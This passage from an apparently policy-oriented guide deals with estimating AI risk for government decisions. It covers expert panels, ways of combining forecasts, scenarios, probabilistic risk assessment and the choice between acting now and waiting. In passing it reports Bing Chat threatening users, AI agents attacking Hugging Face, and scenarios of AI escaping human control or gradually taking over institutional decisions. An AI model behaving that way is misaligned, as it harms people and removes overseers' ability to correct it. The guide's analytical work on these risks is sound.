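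1. In the *coordinative space*, officials and representatives of the other groups set the limits of the discussion, choose the participants, and agree on what to do if there is no consensus.
2. In the *communicative space*, a wider group that includes affected people, independent experts and the system's developers discusses each topic. They judge whether the system clearly constrains people, clearly enables them or has mixed effects, and they record the arguments on each side.
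3. In the *decision space*, facilitators check that the process was fair. Officials then decide under the agreed rules and publish their reasons along with any remaining disagreements.

The participants do not calculate a score. This is reasonable when they disagree about values, since a score would only hide the disagreement, but the result then depends heavily on who takes part. Fourie tries to limit this danger by letting affected people put themselves forward and by excluding experts who work for the developer.

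He admits that the process is slow, and ten working days are too few for it. The analyst can skip it for backups, which hardly anyone has reason to oppose. For limits on cyber functions, she could bring together a patients' representative, a hospital technician and a developer for an afternoon and give ministers a record of what they said, but she should not present the meeting as a public consultation.

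### When there is no attacker

Some harms can't be traced to an attacker or a single event. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that discussions of AI concentrated too much on misuse and accidents. Those categories direct attention to the last step before a harm, such as the person who misused a system or the system that malfunctioned. Structural risks instead come from the circumstances that shape people's choices, including competition, incentives and the behaviour of others. Everyone involved may act sensibly and lawfully and still produce a result that is bad for all of them.

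Accidents are an intermediate case because they involve an event but no attacker. In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which holds that some accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend so closely on each other that failures spread faster than operators can stop them. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more optimistic. They found that organisations can run dangerous systems very safely if they watch for small failures, learn from them, and let the people closest to a problem stop work. The Federation of American Scientists uses both ideas and doubts that these habits will be easy to maintain where AI changes quickly and many organisations share responsibility.

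TVC can cover accidents if the analyst treats a malfunction as the threat. Multiplying the three terms may work better for accidents than for attacks, because no one chooses where a malfunction happens, although badly run hospitals may still have more of them. TVC is much harder to apply to gradual change.

As another invented example, suppose a benefits department has 100 caseworkers who can decide claims without AI. It introduces an AI system that handles most claims well. Each year, 15% of the remaining caseworkers leave, and the department does not replace them. If the system failed, the department would need at least 40 of them to keep urgent payments going. It has 44 left after five years and 38 after six.

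Nobody attacked the department, and the disaster did not happen on any particular day. The threat in the TVC formula is zero because there were no attempts to count, so the risk is also zero. The director had good reason for each year's decision, because the savings were visible and the lost ability had no effect until somebody needed it. A director who kept all 100 caseworkers would have looked wasteful beside colleagues who cut staff. The analyst has to replace the questions she asked about attacks with different ones for this kind of harm.

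| For an attack | For a gradual change |
|---|---|
| Who might attack, and what do they want? | Who gains from each further step, and who bears the cost? |
| How many attempts are there in a year? | How fast is the change, and does it speed itself up? |
| How likely is an attempt to succeed? | At what point does the change become hard to reverse? |
| How much damage does a success do? | What will people no longer be able to do for themselves? |
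| What would stop or discourage the attacker? | What would make it worthwhile for people to stop? |

The chain of causes adapts to this better than TVC does. Bernardi and colleagues apply it to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, in which the "use" is growing reliance on AI by institutions that mean no harm. Reliance can lead to more reliance, because people may find the work of AI systems so hard to check that they need other AI systems to audit it. The initial harm comes when AI makes important decisions on a large scale and nobody can effectively oversee them. Bernardi and colleagues have to stipulate where that point lies, because no obvious event marks it.

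Their three types of adaptation still apply. For avoidance, they suggest limiting automation in the most serious decisions until the systems have proved trustworthy, as medicines must in trials. Defence includes audits, human oversight and protection for whistleblowers. As a remedy, authorities could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, just as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. The Federation of American Scientists warns that human oversight may be only a rubber stamp unless the person who formally approves each decision has the time, information, training and authority to reject it.

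Structural explanations also have weaknesses. Almost any bad outcome has incentives behind it, so a structural explanation is hard to test unless the analyst names something measurable. It can also excuse individuals who made a bad choice when they had a better one. And slow change leaves time to correct it if someone is watching, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption would suggest. The number of caseworkers who can still decide a claim unaided is a good measure because it could prove the worry wrong. If it stays above 40 year after year, the department has kept the ability it needs.

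The remedy also has to change the incentive. Telling the director to be careful would achieve little while every budget round rewards her for cutting staff. The government could require the department to keep 40 trained caseworkers and give it the money to pay them. It could also make the department process claims without AI for one day a year to test whether the 40 can do the work.

Gradual changes also affect the estimates for attacks. Once the department has too few caseworkers left, a successful cyberattack on its computers stops urgent payments instead of slowing them down, and the analyst's damage figure from a few years earlier is far too low. She therefore recommends counting the caseworkers now, which takes one email to the department. It is harder to estimate whether to expect 0.3 attacks a year or 0.9, because she has very few past attacks to go on.

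## Estimating likelihood with few data

The analyst needs to know whether to expect 0.3 or 0.9 attempts a year to disable a hospital in the region, but the region's own record is too short for her to tell. Suppose it shows three attempts in ten years. If attempts occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.06 to 0.88 a year. She can narrow this interval by including data from similar regions. If ten similar regions had 30 attempts in total over the same ten years, the interval for one region would be about 0.20 to 0.43 a year.

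Even the wider count covers a period when attackers had little help from AI. The analyst can't wait for a better count, because AI's cyber abilities are changing faster than anyone can measure them, according to the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. But criminals attacked hospitals long before they had AI, so she can start from the old rate and ask experts only how much AI will change it. People who estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have no comparable starting point. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* examines the precedents they have tried, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and finds that none helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

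### Running a small expert panel

Five experts can answer a question within a week, while she gets on with other work.

1. On day 1, she writes a question with a deadline, a threshold and a named source that will settle the answer.
2. On days 2 and 3, each expert privately sends her a probability and a few sentences of reasons.
3. On day 4, she sends all the estimates and reasons to everyone, without names.
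4. On day 5, each expert privately sends a second estimate and explains any change.
5. On day 6, she combines the second estimates and writes down the disagreements that remain.

Wording the question is the hardest part of estimating likelihood. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) posed a similar question to 67 forecasters, about critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 2026. Settling it requires deciding whether AI enabled the attack, whether a state was behind it and whether the disruption was significant. The question also excludes attacks by criminal gangs. The analyst instead asks: "During 2027, will a cyberattack force any hospital in the region to turn away emergency patients for at least 24 hours, according to the health ministry's incident log?" She doesn't mention AI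 because investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used it.

A precisely worded forecasting question can still exclude the event that matters. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

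Readers can also misinterpret a clear question. One of the institute's earlier surveys asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. An expert would answer "30%" for the slow description whether they were certain of that figure or only considered it their best guess. The answer is a predicted share of votes, but the institute at first described it as the probability of slow progress, then corrected its report.

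An analyst can estimate what AI adds to a risk by asking experts the same question twice, under different assumptions. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did this with a small group of experts. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to support attacks by worms (malware that spreads by itself) was widely available. METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten experienced forecasters conditional questions about faster AI progress. Samples this small are useful for finding out why people disagree, but they give only a rough idea of what experts in general think.

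The five steps are a short version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires in several rounds and receive controlled feedback in between. In a meeting, the first person to speak gives everyone else a number to start from, and a junior member may not want to contradict a senior one. In a Delphi, experts give their estimates before they hear anyone else's, and they can change their minds without embarrassment. However, a misunderstanding takes a day to clear up instead of a minute, and the organiser can distort the result by summarising the experts' reasons badly. The analyst avoids this distortion by passing on the experts' own words.

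Discussion is useful too, provided the final estimates stay private. The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Each year it put the top 2% of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, in teams that could confer online (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The analyst could hold a half-hour call on day 4 for questions about the reasons behind the estimates.

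People who drop out can also change a small panel's result. In the European survey on AI governance, Ojanen and colleagues received 19 answers in the second round, only 12 of them from people who had answered the first. They let newcomers join because they wanted a wide range of views. An analyst who wants to know whether people changed their minds should compare only the answers of those who took part in both rounds.

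### Combining the estimates

Suppose the five second-round estimates are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. There are three common ways to combine them.

- The mean is (2 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 19.4%.
- The median, or middle estimate, is 10%.
- The geometric mean of the odds gives about 12%. The odds are p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 60% becomes 1.5. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives 0.135, and 0.135 / 1.135 is 11.9%.

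The mean of 19.4% depends heavily on the highest estimate. Without the expert who said 60%, it would be 9.25%, but a reader who sees only the mean cannot tell. The median would be 10% whether that expert had said 21% or 99%. The geometric mean of the odds is sensitive to estimates close to zero. If the lowest estimate had been 0.01% instead of 2%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 12% to 4.5%, while the mean would have barely changed and the median would have stayed the same.

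None of the three methods shows how much the experts disagree. Five experts who all said 12% would produce much the same result as these five, but ministers would have far better grounds for relying on it. The choice of method can also decide the policy. If ministers would pay for extra backups only when the chance exceeds 15%, they would pay if they used the mean but not if they used either of the other two methods.

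The analyst therefore has to report why the fifth expert said 60%. He may repair hospital systems after attacks and know that intruders have already broken into a supplier that several local hospitals share. If so, the best estimate is probably close to his, and the other four are lower because those experts did not know about the break-in. Or he may have counted hospitals that turned patients away for an hour, in which case he answered a different question and should replace the 60% with a new estimate. No formula can distinguish these two cases, because the number is the same in both.

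The Good Judgment Project also "extremized" its combined forecasts, moving them further from 50%. This makes sense if each forecaster has different evidence that points the same way, because the combined evidence is stronger than any one person's share. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, for example, would turn the panel's 12% into about 5%. That would be a mistake here because four of the panelists may have read the same reports, and the fifth may know something they don't.

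The analyst can check the panel's 12% against her earlier estimates of the number of attempts and their chance of success. If successful attacks average r a year, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − e^(−r). She estimated 0.9 attempts a year, each with a 0.3 chance of success, which gives r = 0.27 and a 24% chance of at least one success. If the panel was judging the same kind of event, its 12% implies about half as many successful attacks. She should ask the experts which of her two estimates they think is too high.

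### How well experts have forecast AI

The best evidence on experts' forecasts of AI comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled so far. These include questions on four AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group gave to each actual result.

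| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this overstates their error by counting one mistake four times, because every result depended on how quickly language models improved.

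The institute's newer project surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first three surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote more than 460,000 words in all explaining their answers, which is far more care than most opinion polls get. Repeating the surveys also shows who changes their mind.

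The panel also underestimated AI. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, years ahead of the forecast. According to a comment under the article, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

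The spring 2026 forecasts were closer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports experts' forecasts of the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This was still below the forecast, but most of the predicted increase had occurred with more than seven months of the year left.

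Experts overestimate the progress of some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected direct air capture to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide as it did. An adviser who adjusted every technology forecast to assume faster progress would have made these errors worse.

For AI, the forecasting record justifies a limited correction. The errors concern what models can do, and a model's test score is weak evidence about whether an attack will disable a hospital. The analyst should therefore test her timetable against a capability arriving sooner than her panel expects, but she should not scale up the panel's 12% estimate for attacks. Even for capabilities, a fixed adjustment could correct the same error twice, because forecasters learn from their errors. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters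 considerably raised their estimates of AI's importance by 2040.

Simple trend extrapolation is a good check on expert forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the formula either. Many of the settled questions concerned things that change slowly, which favours such formulas.

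The analyst can apply this check to cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they continued to grow at that rate, they would reach about $43 billion in 2028 and $87 billion in 2031. In the summer 2026 survey, the median expert predicted $50 billion and $70 billion for those years if AI progresses rapidly, and $35 billion and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. Even the rapid-progress forecast for 2031 is below the trend. Two points make a weak trend, and growth may well slow, but the analyst should ask her panel why they expect it to. She should not apply the totals themselves to hospitals, since many respondents expected AI-assisted deception and fraud to drive the losses.

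The most important forecasts are the hardest to score. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Nobody can check these numbers for decades, and one of the two estimates for 2100 will never be tested because progress can't be both slow and rapid. Relying on the forecasters with the best short-term records doesn't solve the problem, because short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

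### Scenarios in place of probabilities

When experts cannot agree on a probability, the analyst can describe several futures and ask what each would mean for hospitals, without estimating how likely each is. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three views of AI that can serve as scenarios. In the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped, and what matters is how people sell it, buy it and believe in it. In the "normal technology" view, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold, people and institutions still decide what happens. In the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become actors whose behaviour no longer follows from human intentions.

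Each view also relies on its own precedents. People who compare AI to cryptocurrencies expect disappointment, those who compare it to electricity expect decades of adjustment, and those who compare it to the evolution of a more intelligent species expect a struggle for control. The table applies the three views to the hospital case, using the illustrative rates from earlier.

| View | Attempts on the region's hospitals | Main danger for hospitals |
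|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Stay near 0.3 a year, because AI adds little to what criminals can already do | They spend money on AI security products that don't work and put off buying backups |
| Normal technology | Rise towards 0.9 a year as less skilled criminals obtain the tools | Criminals adopt AI sooner than hospitals do, and staff rely too much on AI that sometimes fails |
| Autonomous power | No longer depend on how many criminals there are | An AI system attacks, or disrupts services by accident, and there is nobody to deter or arrest |

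The evidence does not support the three views equally. The mirage view is hard to defend for cyberattacks, because models have completed simulated attacks in government tests, though it may be right about particular products that hospitals buy. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is an early example of what the autonomous power view predicts, but it is weak evidence for that view's larger claim that AI may escape human control altogether.

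Scenarios make assumptions visible and let people who disagree about the future discuss the same plan. They can also mislead, because a detailed story seems more convincing than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true. Ministers who see three scenarios may treat them as equally likely, or settle on the middle one because it looks moderate. The scenarios can also overlap, since AI could disappoint most businesses and still be very useful to criminals.

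*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reviews methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The methods are expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on trends in computing power, and scenarios. Forecasts from the surveys, markets and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues regard as a stronger signal than a shift in any one of them. The signal is probably weaker than three independent confirmations would be, because forecasters watch the same new AI models and read each other's work.

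Researchers have found large gaps in the methods for estimating likelihood. Few forecasts about AGI can be checked yet, so nobody knows which forecasters to trust. Leading tests of AI models often become too easy within two years. Outsiders cannot continuously track what the newest AI models can do, and no independent reviewer has checked the most influential forecasting models.

The wording of a question also strongly affects forecasts. In one large survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, changing how a question is framed can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement, because it persists among colleagues with the same training and data.

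Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios and to prepare for any scenario that is plausible and serious. They also want forecasters to ask how a policy would change the outcome, since a minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether her decision would affect it. Language models wrote most of the paper's first draft under human direction, and people revised it and checked the facts. Readers should look up the survey behind an important number before using it.

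### Describing uncertainty without probabilities

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability combines two kinds of uncertainty that ministers need to see separately. Lohn (2026) explains the difference in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

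- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate a *probability* of 1/3.
- You know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this *belief*.
- Only two sides are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars. He calls this 4/6 *plausibility*.

The roll is random, but you also don't know what is on three of the sides. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, measures that ignorance. Lohn represents an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C / (C + N).

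Different states of mind can produce the same probability. The hospital expert who said 60% might mean [0.6, 0.4, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.06, 0.04, 0.9], a slight lean based on very little evidence. In the second case, belief is only 6% and plausibility is 96%, and ministers who heard this would probably want to find out more before spending money.

Lohn also shows that people can disagree less than their probabilities suggest. In a study he cites, a group worried about AI gave a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100, and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%. Both groups could have the same 0.05% belief in extinction if the sceptics were much more certain that it won't happen and the worried group thought it knew almost nothing. Their disagreement would then be about the evidence against extinction. Nobody asked them the extra questions needed to check this, so it is only a possibility, and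 Lohn thinks their written reasons point to a real difference in belief as well.

He proposes that policymakers continue to ask how likely a risk is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The mathematics is harder to use than the questions. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both are undecided about the rest, and their evidence is independent, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard one, discards the conflict and rescales, which gives a belief of 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility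 of 32%. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. For a yes-or-no question, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 17%.

The same two estimates can therefore produce 3%, 4%, 17% or 32%. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming. He also acknowledges that experts have had less practice at estimating belief than probability, so their answers may be less accurate.

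A more basic objection is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states one. Suppose extra backups cost $4.5 million and would save $30 million if an attack disabled a hospital that year. On average, they are worth buying if the chance of such an attack is above 15%. A minister who looks only at average costs and refuses to buy them is acting as if the chance were lower, even if she says nobody can know it. The Federation of American Scientists makes the broader point that policymakers cannot avoid making assumptions about where AI is heading.

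As the objection says, a belief of 6% and a plausibility of 96% do not settle whether to buy the backups. But the minister's decision shows only whether she judged the likelihood to be above or below 15%, not whether she had good evidence or was guessing. That difference affects how much she should pay for better information. The analyst can address both concerns by telling ministers the break-even figure, whether the panel's estimate is above or below it, and how strong the evidence is in each direction.

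Lohn's case is also weaker for cyberattacks on hospitals than for human extinction. He notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics, so ordinary probability often works for them. An analyst can use probabilities for familiar kinds of attack and keep Lohn's extra questions for the new part, which is how much AI will change how many attacks occur and how often they succeed.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

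An analyst with months instead of days could replace the panel's single number with a model of how attacks happen. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. A version for AI from 2025 has six steps:

1. Define the scenarios that could lead to harm.
2. Break each one into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate what those quantities would be if nobody could use AI models to cause the harm.
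4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on particular tests.
5. Estimate how each indicator changes the quantities.
6. Combine everything into a statement such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y of damage in a year".

The method has been tried on cyberattacks, using nine models that each divide a type of attack into stages. Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. The simulated experts are cheap and quick, but copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

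The table shows what a very small version might look like for one region's hospitals. All the numbers are invented, and they multiply to the same totals as before.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups able to attack | 3 | 6 | Whether open-weight models can complete a simulated attack |
| Attempts per group each year | 0.1 | 0.15 | Cost of running a model through a simulated attack |
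| Chance of getting in | 0.5 | 0.6 | Test scores on the skills needed to get in |
| Chance of disabling the hospital once inside | 0.4 | 0.5 | Share of a simulated attack that models complete |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $60 million | None yet |

The extra work lets the analyst see where AI matters most. Here the number of capable groups doubles, while the chance of getting in rises by only a fifth. When a new open-weight model comes out, she can also revise one or two rows instead of reconvening the whole panel. If two experts disagree about the total, she can find the row on which their estimates differ.

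A model can also estimate the chance of an unusually bad year, which an average does not show. If there are 0.27 successful attacks a year on average, and they are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 24%. The chance of two or more, which would cost at least $120 million, is 3%. To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, analysts give each row a range. A computer then repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing a new value from every range each time, to produce a spread of possible losses.

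Step 5 is the weakest part. A test score shows what a model did in a laboratory, but experts still have to judge how many more criminals will attack a hospital's network as a result. Scenarios that nobody thought of add nothing to the estimate, and the independence assumption fails if one flaw exposes several hospitals at once. In ten days, the analyst can fill in the table with the panel's medians and mark the rows where the experts disagree most. If they disagree most about the number of criminal groups, a call to the police cybercrime unit will probably improve the estimate more than a second panel would.

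## Deciding whether to act now or wait

The analyst has two estimates of the chance that an attack disables a hospital next year. Her panel put it at 12%, and she calculated 24%. Extra backups are worth buying if the chance is above 15%, so the two estimates lead to different decisions. Ministers could wait for better evidence, but an attack might come first.

### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts prepared for governments in January 2025, framed the evidence dilemma around sudden jumps in capability, which could leave a government unprepared if it waited. Its objection to acting early was that measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that early action can also entrench measures that don't work. This objection is more serious because an entrenched measure keeps costing money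 and may block a better one.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent the evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since an engineer's worried email can help a plaintiff win a lawsuit against them. And some risks leave little evidence until it is too late, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it.

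Casper and colleagues also point to industries that tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but a weaker reason to stop asking for evidence about AI. Researchers already had strong evidence against tobacco when the companies disputed it, and they don't have that for many AI risks.

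The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Suppose a government sets a threshold of computing power badly. If the threshold triggers a ban, the mistake may keep a useful product off the market, but if it triggers registration, a few companies fill in unnecessary forms.

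They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine in February 2025, while Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent assessments. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

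Opponents of early rules emphasise harms that are hard to see, such as research projects that never begin. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than startups, obstacles to open-source development, and restrictions that weaken defensive uses of AI. They also warn that anyone can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

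Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) sets out the downsides of extraordinary measures. It responds to a writer who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but wants to restrict what companies can release, because new capabilities may emerge in many dangerous fields. Narayanan and Kapoor again favour resilience and discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their earlier work, arguing that governments should not give a risk low priority because it is speculative, or put off preparing because it is not immediate.

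Casper and colleagues criticise an article in which 17 researchers asked for a high standard of evidence, and they point out that five of the 17 had industry ties not named in the article. But the researchers asked for that standard only where policy is "highly committal". Registering a model commits people to very little, so both sides could support it. They disagree about measures that are expensive or hard to reverse.

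But process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the burden of misdirected paperwork practically negligible. That is plausible for a company that spends billions on computing, but less plausible for a small hospital, where the technician who repairs the flaws would also have to write the incident reports.

### What waiting is worth

The value of waiting depends on how soon the evidence will come and how much of the harm in the meantime people can undo. Suppose a measure costs c, and there is a probability p that the danger is real. If the government acts now, it pays c either way. If it waits until the evidence settles the question, it pays nothing when the danger is not real. When the danger is real, it pays c and also suffers d, the lasting damage done during the wait. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if:

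p × (c + d) < c, or d < c × (1 − p) / p

For example, suppose the measure costs 10 units and the danger has an even chance of being real. Waiting is then better as long as the lasting damage stays below 10 units. If damage builds up at 2 units a month, ministers can wait five months for the evidence. If people can later undo four-fifths of the damage, ministers can wait 25 months. But if the danger is 80% likely to be real, the lasting damage has to stay below 2.5 units. At 2 units a month, with none of it undone, ministers can wait about five weeks.

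The formula assumes that the evidence will be conclusive, but it may not be. In the announcement of its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a long laboratory trial it supported to find out whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A government that waited for this trial would have suffered the harm from delay and still not known what to do.

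The case for acting early is also stronger when a measure is easy to undo. If the government can cancel a contract after six months, signing it early risks only six months of payments. A statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it, so passing one early risks far more, and there is a better case for learning more first.

### Comparing regrets

The formula needs a probability, and for many AI risks nobody has a reliable one. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) notes that governments may know that AI can assist with cyberattacks but not how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. It describes a new guide that recommends policymakers reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the capacity to adapt, rather than rely only on predictions.

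An analyst can compare policies without assigning probabilities by calculating regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the future that occurs. The table uses the three trajectories introduced earlier: AI as an overhyped mirage, as a normal technology that people still direct, and as an autonomous power. Each cell shows an invented loss, including the cost of the policy, with the regret in brackets.

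| Policy | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 (30) | 30 (0) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (10) | 200 (160) | 160 |
| Staged measures with triggers | 10 (10) | 30 (0) | 65 (25) | **25** |

If AI turns out to be a mirage, waiting loses nothing and acting now loses 30, a regret of 30. If AI becomes an autonomous power, the best available loss is 40 and a government that waited loses 200, a regret of 160. Staged measures begin with cheap steps and add expensive ones when a trigger, a measurable condition fixed in advance, is met. They are never far from the best choice, so a government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible should choose them.

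This result depends on the trigger firing in time. If it fires late, and the staged measures lose 90 instead of 65 under autonomous power, their largest regret rises to 50 and acting now becomes the better choice. The two policies are equally good when that loss is 70.

The rule ignores how likely each trajectory is. Staging is better than acting now by 20 in a mirage, equal to it with a normal technology, and worse by 25 with an autonomous power. Staging is therefore better on average only if autonomous power is less than 0.8 times as likely as a mirage. An analyst who gives the mirage 5% and autonomous power 10% should act now. If she rules out the mirage, acting now is also the better choice on regret. Since the mirage view is hard to defend for cyberattacks in general, she can justify staging only for particular measures that might prove unnecessary.

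Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the answer. Suppose an official proposes disconnecting all public services from the internet, with losses of 100, 100 and 30 in the three trajectories. This lowers the best available loss under autonomous power, the third trajectory, from 40 to 30. The largest regret of staging then rises from 25 to 35, while that of acting now stays at 30, so acting now becomes the preferred option. Ministers should therefore ask which options an adviser included and why.

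Finally, the table counts losses to the treasury and losses to patients equally. A government that cares more about deaths than about wasted money would have to weight the losses differently before comparing them.

### Planning for the shorter timeline

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security and safety measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines for AI progress. They argue that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would do much more harm than building AI model testing facilities before they are needed. This argument is convincing for testing facilities, but other security measures can be far more expensive.

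Suppose a measure would prevent 50 units of harm if the short timeline is right and none if it is wrong. If the measure itself does 2 units of harm, it is worth adopting whenever the short timeline has more than a 4% chance of being right, so assuming that timeline will nearly always lead to the right decision. If the measure does 40 units of harm, the chance has to be above 80%, and assuming the short timeline without evidence that it is that likely could lead to the wrong decision.

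If the government can cancel the expensive measure partway, a lower probability of a short timeline is enough to justify starting it. Suppose the government can cancel after spending 8 units, once it learns that progress is slow. It then gains 10 units if the short timeline is right and loses 8 if it is wrong, so the measure is worthwhile if the short timeline has more than a 44% chance of being right.

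The advice therefore applies to measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, but not to a permanent ban on AI models that can find software flaws. Suitable measures include testing open-weight models, drafting an order that ministers may never sign, and rehearsing work without computers.

Assuming the shortest timeline can also lead analysts to give up on slow measures too early. A statute that takes 33 months on the analyst's timetable might be abandoned as too late, but it may be the best protection hospitals have if AI progresses more slowly. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready under the shortest timelines. Governments should use the short timeline to decide what to do first, without cancelling slow measures that would be valuable on a longer one.

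They also match the timing of policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a capability, because waiting for widespread use would be too late. Help for displaced workers can wait for observed effects on jobs, but governments have to set up the means of delivering it years in advance.

### Setting a trigger

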